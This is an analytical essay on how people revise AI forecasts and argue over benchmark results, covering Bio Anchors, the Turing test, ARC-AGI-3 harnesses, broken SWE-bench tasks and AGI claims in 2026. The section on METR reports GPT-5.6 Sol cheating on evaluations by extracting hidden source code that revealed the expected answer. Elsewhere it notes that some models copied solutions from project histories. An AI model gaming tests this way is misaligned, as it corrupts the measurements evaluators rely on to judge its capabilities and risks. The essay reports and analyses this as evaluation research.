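In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a report known as Bio Anchors. She wanted to forecast when someone could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation required from several comparisons with biology, including one with the human brain, and then projected how fast the supply would grow. Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives her forecast as a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

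Alexander returned to the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), when 2052 looked far too late to most people in the field. He relied on John Crox's comparison of the growth rates that Cotra and a later modeller had assumed with those that Epoch AI had measured. The figures are yearly multiples, and the 2.8 is calculated from the two numbers below it.

| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
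| Computing power used in training | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Combined | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Alexander says the gap to close was about a factor of a trillion. Closing it takes 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic efficiency cuts the time from 22 years to 13, so that estimate accounts for nearly all of the error. The real model is more complicated, but when Crox put the measured rates into its later version, the date for AGI moved to 2030.

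It matters that Cotra had flagged this number in 2020, because a single wrong number is an easy excuse to invent afterwards. She wrote then that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI and cut the rate to about 30%, but the measured rate was 200%. Her adjustment made the error worse, though the study's own figure would also have been far too low.

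Others noticed the problem in time. After Cotra moved her median to 2040 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader asked whether she still thought that efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, since newer data suggested one year. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained even earlier that a forecast with so many parts depended on a figure she had barely studied.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects the diagnosis and argues that the method was broken in a way that correcting one input can't repair. One of the biological comparisons used all the computation done by animals during evolution, most of which happened in nematode worms. The reply argues that a method that produces such a figure doesn't reflect reality, even if a silly high estimate happens to cancel a silly low one. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner,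 and had warned at the time that averaging guesses about something nobody understands would not give a good answer. The reply contends that he was right, that Cotra was wrong, and that nothing else should count.

Judging forecasters only by accuracy leaves no room for excuses, but it gives a single forecast too much weight. Yudkowsky also expected a change of approach that ordinary measures of progress would not capture. The two sides disagree about whether that has happened, and each can cite the part of Yudkowsky's argument that supports his view. Alexander thinks the trends have mostly held. His critic points to AI models that improve by using more computation on each answer, a method Cotra's model left out.

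Both also write as if the outcome were already known. Nobody has built transformative AI by Cotra's definition, so the 2052 forecast has so far been contradicted only by measured growth rates and current opinion. The growth rates are good evidence, but agreement with current opinion is much weaker evidence, because a corrected model that gives 2030 when everybody already expects transformative AI around 2030 has not yet predicted anything new.

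Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* had set out another defence years before. If the report only showed roughly how late transformative AI could arrive, an early arrival would not refute it. This defence was not an afterthought, but it makes a forecast that might have guided plans for the 2030s of little use for them.

Cotra has since conceded an error before the forecast came due. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. She thought there was an 80% chance that the figure would stay under about 40 hours. In February METR, where she now works, estimated it at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In her post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she restated her old numbers, called them much too conservative, and replaced them with a guess of over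 100 hours.

This is close to the opposite of how a hedgehog reacts, and she may have overreacted, since the 12-hour estimate had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. She also doubts that METR can build tasks long enough to measure 100 hours, so her new forecast may be harder to check than the one it replaced.

### Forecasts that nobody made

Audiences also distort old predictions. People who doubt that AI is close often cite the field's founders, who supposedly promised human-level machines within a few years. In a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these predictions to their sources and concluded that the early hype was real but that people commonly exaggerate it.

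The most extreme example comes from a 1970 article in *Life*, which quoted Marvin Minsky, one of those founders, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Donald Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists gives a better idea of opinion at the time. In that survey, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

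Minsky later recalled that he had shared John McCarthy's view that such a machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, and notes that Minsky's memory of 1970 may be inaccurate. Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment makes that a reasonable concern. Minsky had been optimistic in print, writing in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

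Muehlhauser is perhaps too kind to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In context, Simon expected people to keep many jobs because they would have a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines are also able to do, if the machines are more valuable elsewhere. So the context softens his forecast about employment but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do.

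### The same allowance for everyone

Optimists and pessimists both defend their predictions as "just early", so this defence is useful for checking that both get the same treatment. The table compares how long each forecaster told people to wait with how long people have waited. For Amodei, the count stops at May 2026, the date of Anthropic's figure. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good as guessing in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978.

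| Forecast | Announced wait | Wait so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich: England gone | 29 years | 55 years | 1.9 |
| Amodei: 90% of code | 6 months | 14 months | 2.3 |
| Simon: any human work | 20 years | 66 years | 3.3 |
| Good: explosion of progress | 16 years | 64 years | 4.0 |

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that her prediction will come true by its deadline, and thinks the chance of success is the same each month. She should give only about a 2% chance that she will still be waiting after 2.3 times as long, and less than 1% after 3.3 times. For a forecaster who offers even odds, as Ehrlich did, the chance of still waiting after 1.9 times as long is about 27%. His prediction was the most absurd of the four, but the miss should count least against him because he claimed so little confidence in it. Zitron's predictions have no dates, so they can't go in the table, and that should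 count against them.

The criteria for honest revision set out earlier also help distinguish cases that look alike. Alexander excuses Bio Anchors because one number was wrong. A sceptic who predicted that AI companies would run out of money could likewise blame the whole failure on one number, the rate of revenue growth. Anyone who accepts the first excuse has to consider the second. The excuse is stronger for Cotra because she named her weakest number in advance and others then measured it. A sceptic who had written in 2024 that his case depended on slow revenue growth, and that he had hardly studied it, would deserve the same allowance. A sceptic who had said that only a fool could expect such growth would not deserve it, and neither would an equally certain optimist.

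## Disputes over whether an AI system has passed a test

When an AI system scores highly on a test, people argue about what the score means, much as a forecaster whose prediction fails can argue about what she meant by it. Enthusiasts complain that critics raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Critics reply that the machine passed without having the ability the test was supposed to detect.

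### The AI effect

Enthusiasts complain that a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. Researchers call this the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field, that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, from the same year, credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a shorter version, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

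Hofstadter himself later gave a well-known example. In his book he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

He had little choice, even though this looks like a moved goalpost. Deep Blue played chess superbly and could do nothing else, so either it was generally intelligent or he had been wrong to think that superb chess required general intelligence. He openly admitted that he had been wrong. It would be harder to excuse a critic who had called chess the summit of human thought and then decided after 1997 that the real test had always been Go.

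In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Santoro and Monin reported five studies, with 5,111 participants in total, on how news about AI changes people's idea of human nature. They first sorted 20 human attributes into ones that people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and ones that people think only humans have, such as a personality or beliefs.

In the main experiment, according to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

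So a single article can shift people's standards even when they have nothing at stake. But the participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence, and none of them had named a test and then abandoned it. The shift may also have been reasonable, since anyone who takes "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart" has good reason to answer differently after learning that machines can use logic.

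### Passing without the ability

Examiners use tests to assess a wider ability that they can't observe directly. Suppose 90% of people who understand a subject pass an exam in it, and 5% of people who don't understand it also pass. A person's pass then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of understanding. If a machine trained on thousands of similar exams would pass 90% of the time whether or not it understood the subject, the ratio is 1, and its pass is no evidence of understanding.

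In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle give the right reply to any typed question, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He says he can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery store was grown, but he would inspect it more carefully if he knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit. He argues that this wouldn't be prejudice against the imitations.

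The argument is sound, but anyone who dislikes a result can also use it. The criteria for honest revision suggest three questions for each case: whether anyone wrote the standard down beforehand, who changed it, and whether people would have accepted the change before they knew the result.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, but he never said what score would count as a pass.

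Programs did badly on the Turing test for decades. According to Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the annual Loebner Prize contest ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, which was reserved for a system that passed convincingly. The paper also describes a large public game in which people chatted with a single partner and recognised a chatbot only 60% of the time. This result already met Turing's figure, though in an easier version of his game.

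For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) registered their design, then ran the full game with students and people recruited online. Each judge messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human.

| System | Judges who chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
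| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

If judges couldn't tell a system from a human, it would score 50%. GPT-4.5 scored higher, so judges took it for the human more often than they picked the actual human. The low scores at the bottom of the table show that judges were not simply guessing. But the researchers had told the two best models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet slang. Without that instruction, both scored a little under 40%, which is above Turing's 30% but below 50%. Whether they passed therefore depends on the pass mark, which nobody had agreed on.

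Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), object that systems pass by exploiting superficial cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. They cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges at an event in 2014. A 1960s program also fools nearly a quarter of judges, which somewhat supports their view that the test is easy.

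Critics objected to the Turing test long before the 2025 result. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass by looking up stored replies, and in 1995 *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, by Hayes and Ford, urged researchers to give up the test. Anyone who agreed with them then can reject the result without moving the goalposts, but someone who had cited the unclaimed Loebner Prize as proof of what machines lack, and noticed the test's flaws only in 2025, has moved them. The wager between Kurzweil and Kapor offers a harder version of the test, with written rules that require two-hour interviews.

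### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with the median for people who completed the level.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised this harness in July, five weeks before the company released GPT-6 Astra. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest part of the game's history once the record grew too long.

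OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning and summarise a long history instead of cutting it. With those two settings, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day of the launch in September, reports Astra's scores on a set of games that is not fully public. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter, which uses the features OpenAI had asked for. The run with the Provider Adapter cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", so the way the harness handled memory made more difference than extra thinking.

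OpenAI claimed in its launch post that Astra had saturated the test, scoring 99.9%. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The Next Web also traces a misleading comparison that spread after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. The Next Web admits that its own coverage made the same mistake.

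ARC Prize published the standard before the result, and OpenAI asked for the change after one model scored poorly but before the next scored well. ARC Prize then added the second harness while keeping the first, and it labels their results separately. The reason for the change also applies to other companies' models, since a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Sceptics therefore can't dismiss the 99.9% as a trick that works only for OpenAI, but the score also doesn't show that OpenAI leads models that ran on the standard harness.

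"Human level" is ambiguous here as well. Every environment was solved by at least one human tester, but OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If the other games are about as hard, even Astra's 62.7% beat the average tester's score.

ARC Prize handled its own forecast fairly. It had expected AI systems to still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games, but it reported that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It had also said when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not add that caveat in response to Astra's result.

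OpenAI was less careful with its own figures. An advance copy of its launch post gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result for Astra at maximum effort, while the published version gave the best score from six effort settings. The difference is only about one point, but *Fortune* found that OpenAI had changed five other figures after publication, mostly in Astra's favour. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise one.

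### When the model cheats

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
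| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have. Leaving those attempts out also affects the estimate, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

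METR's standard rule, adopted before this result, counts cheating as failure. METR kept the rule, published all three figures and called none of them robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Someone who expects fast progress could prefer the 270-hour figure and might argue that finding the answer key takes skill, but she would have to explain why she hadn't wanted earlier models to get credit for cheating.

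METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That was a sensible way to assess the risk, but Sol can't also count as new evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret the result.

### Tests that OpenAI recommended and withdrew

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs whose faults came up in the discussion of Epoch AI's survey, to try to fix a faulty test. In 2024 the company had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up on the revised test that February.

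Some of the tests required details that weren't in the instructions, which makes models look worse than they are. In one case, a correct solution failed unless it named a new function `get_annotation`. Models had also seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve.

OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July it had audited that test too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

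The top score of 80.3% is suspicious. The engineers who checked the tasks judged 34.1% of them broken, and a model that failed all of those could score at most about 66%. Some broken tasks are too easy, chiefly the 9.4% of all tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes, and passing all of those would raise the maximum to about 75%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have met some unstated or misleading requirements, either by guessing well or because it had seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

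OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in discrediting tests on which its progress has slowed, and scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It also looked for faulty problems only among those that its model o3 often failed, where it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. But nobody would have defended a test that rejects correct answers, before or after the result, and OpenAI had removed problems for the same reason in 2024. It also published examples that others can check, and the second audit discredited a test on which scores were rising quickly.

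The damage to the larger dispute is limited, because *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both expected models to reach the top of such benchmarks.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Harnesses and faulty problems at least leave people arguing about a particular test. AGI has no agreed test. In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, who argued that it had already arrived. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments.)

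According to Daily Nous, they use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. People credit each other with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head, and current models perform like experts in many fields. They argue that also requiring a body or independent goals would hold machines to a higher standard than people. Stephen Hawking, for example, communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

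Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that the comment redefined AGI, which they say used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition predates today's models, but it describes a scale and sets no threshold for general intelligence that Chen and his colleagues could have lowered.

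The philosopher Daniel Story, writing at Daily Nous, found a clearer shift within the comment itself. The comment defines AGI by what humans can do, then describes critics as biased when they include tasks that involve moving a body. This changes the standard partway through the argument, in a way that favors the comment's conclusion. Restricting the definition to tasks that someone can do by text would have avoided the problem.

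Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism of language models is enough to explain their behaviour without appeal to understanding. He says that establishing AGI would require showing that a system's behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain. No machine that follows its design could meet this condition, so no result could change his mind. Humans would also fail it if neuroscientists completely explained the brain.

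*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, proposes resolving these disputes by treating human-level intelligence as a cluster of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. This is probably right, but it lets both sides keep making the same claims as before.

### The quarrel over Astra

Earlier in 2026, Greg Brockman thought AGI was close but not yet here. At Astra's launch in September, he said, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman's statement was not an official declaration, and reads his "Welcome to the AGI era" as a claim about how people will one day look back on this period.

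OpenAI did have a written standard, its 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The looser phrase about being smarter than humans, which the company had already used in 2023, is much easier to satisfy. Bauschard thinks the public evidence does not show that Astra meets the economic standard. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who made the same claim, named any definition, test or threshold. Brockman's claim in September would have been much more informative if he had said in August which score would count as AGI.

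Critics should be equally clear about what would satisfy them. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and plans another, harder benchmark. It could keep adding harder benchmarks forever, but its co-founder François Chollet had already named a stopping point in December 2024. He wrote that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

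In November the dispute shifted to superintelligence. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Inc. Russia, the proof was more than 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check each step. By 27 November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof.

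Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who replied that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. One reader answered that the 17-year-old had been training for 17 years, and another said that driverless cars already carry paying customers.

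LeCun had already used the example of the learner driver in a 2022 paper on what AI lacks, so he did not invent this standard in response to the proof. His view is consistent, but it has little bearing on definitions of AGI that cover only mental work.

The proof is more awkward for Quattrociocchi and colleagues. In February they discounted AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some problems remain unsolved because they are obscure rather than difficult. That reason doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof stands, they will need to rely on their other objections, such as that AI lacks persistent goals and is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, or say how much the proof has changed their view.

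They can still find support for those objections. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. At a conference on 1 December, Sam Altman called OpenAI's next models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. ETV Bharat's report of the speech, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), mentions no claim about AGI.

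Legg, whose 2007 definition the critics cite, is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. Inc. Russia reports that in late November he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. That nearly doubles the odds, so he evidently treated the recent results as substantial evidence. His forecast also implies that AGI, by whatever definition he now uses, had not yet arrived.
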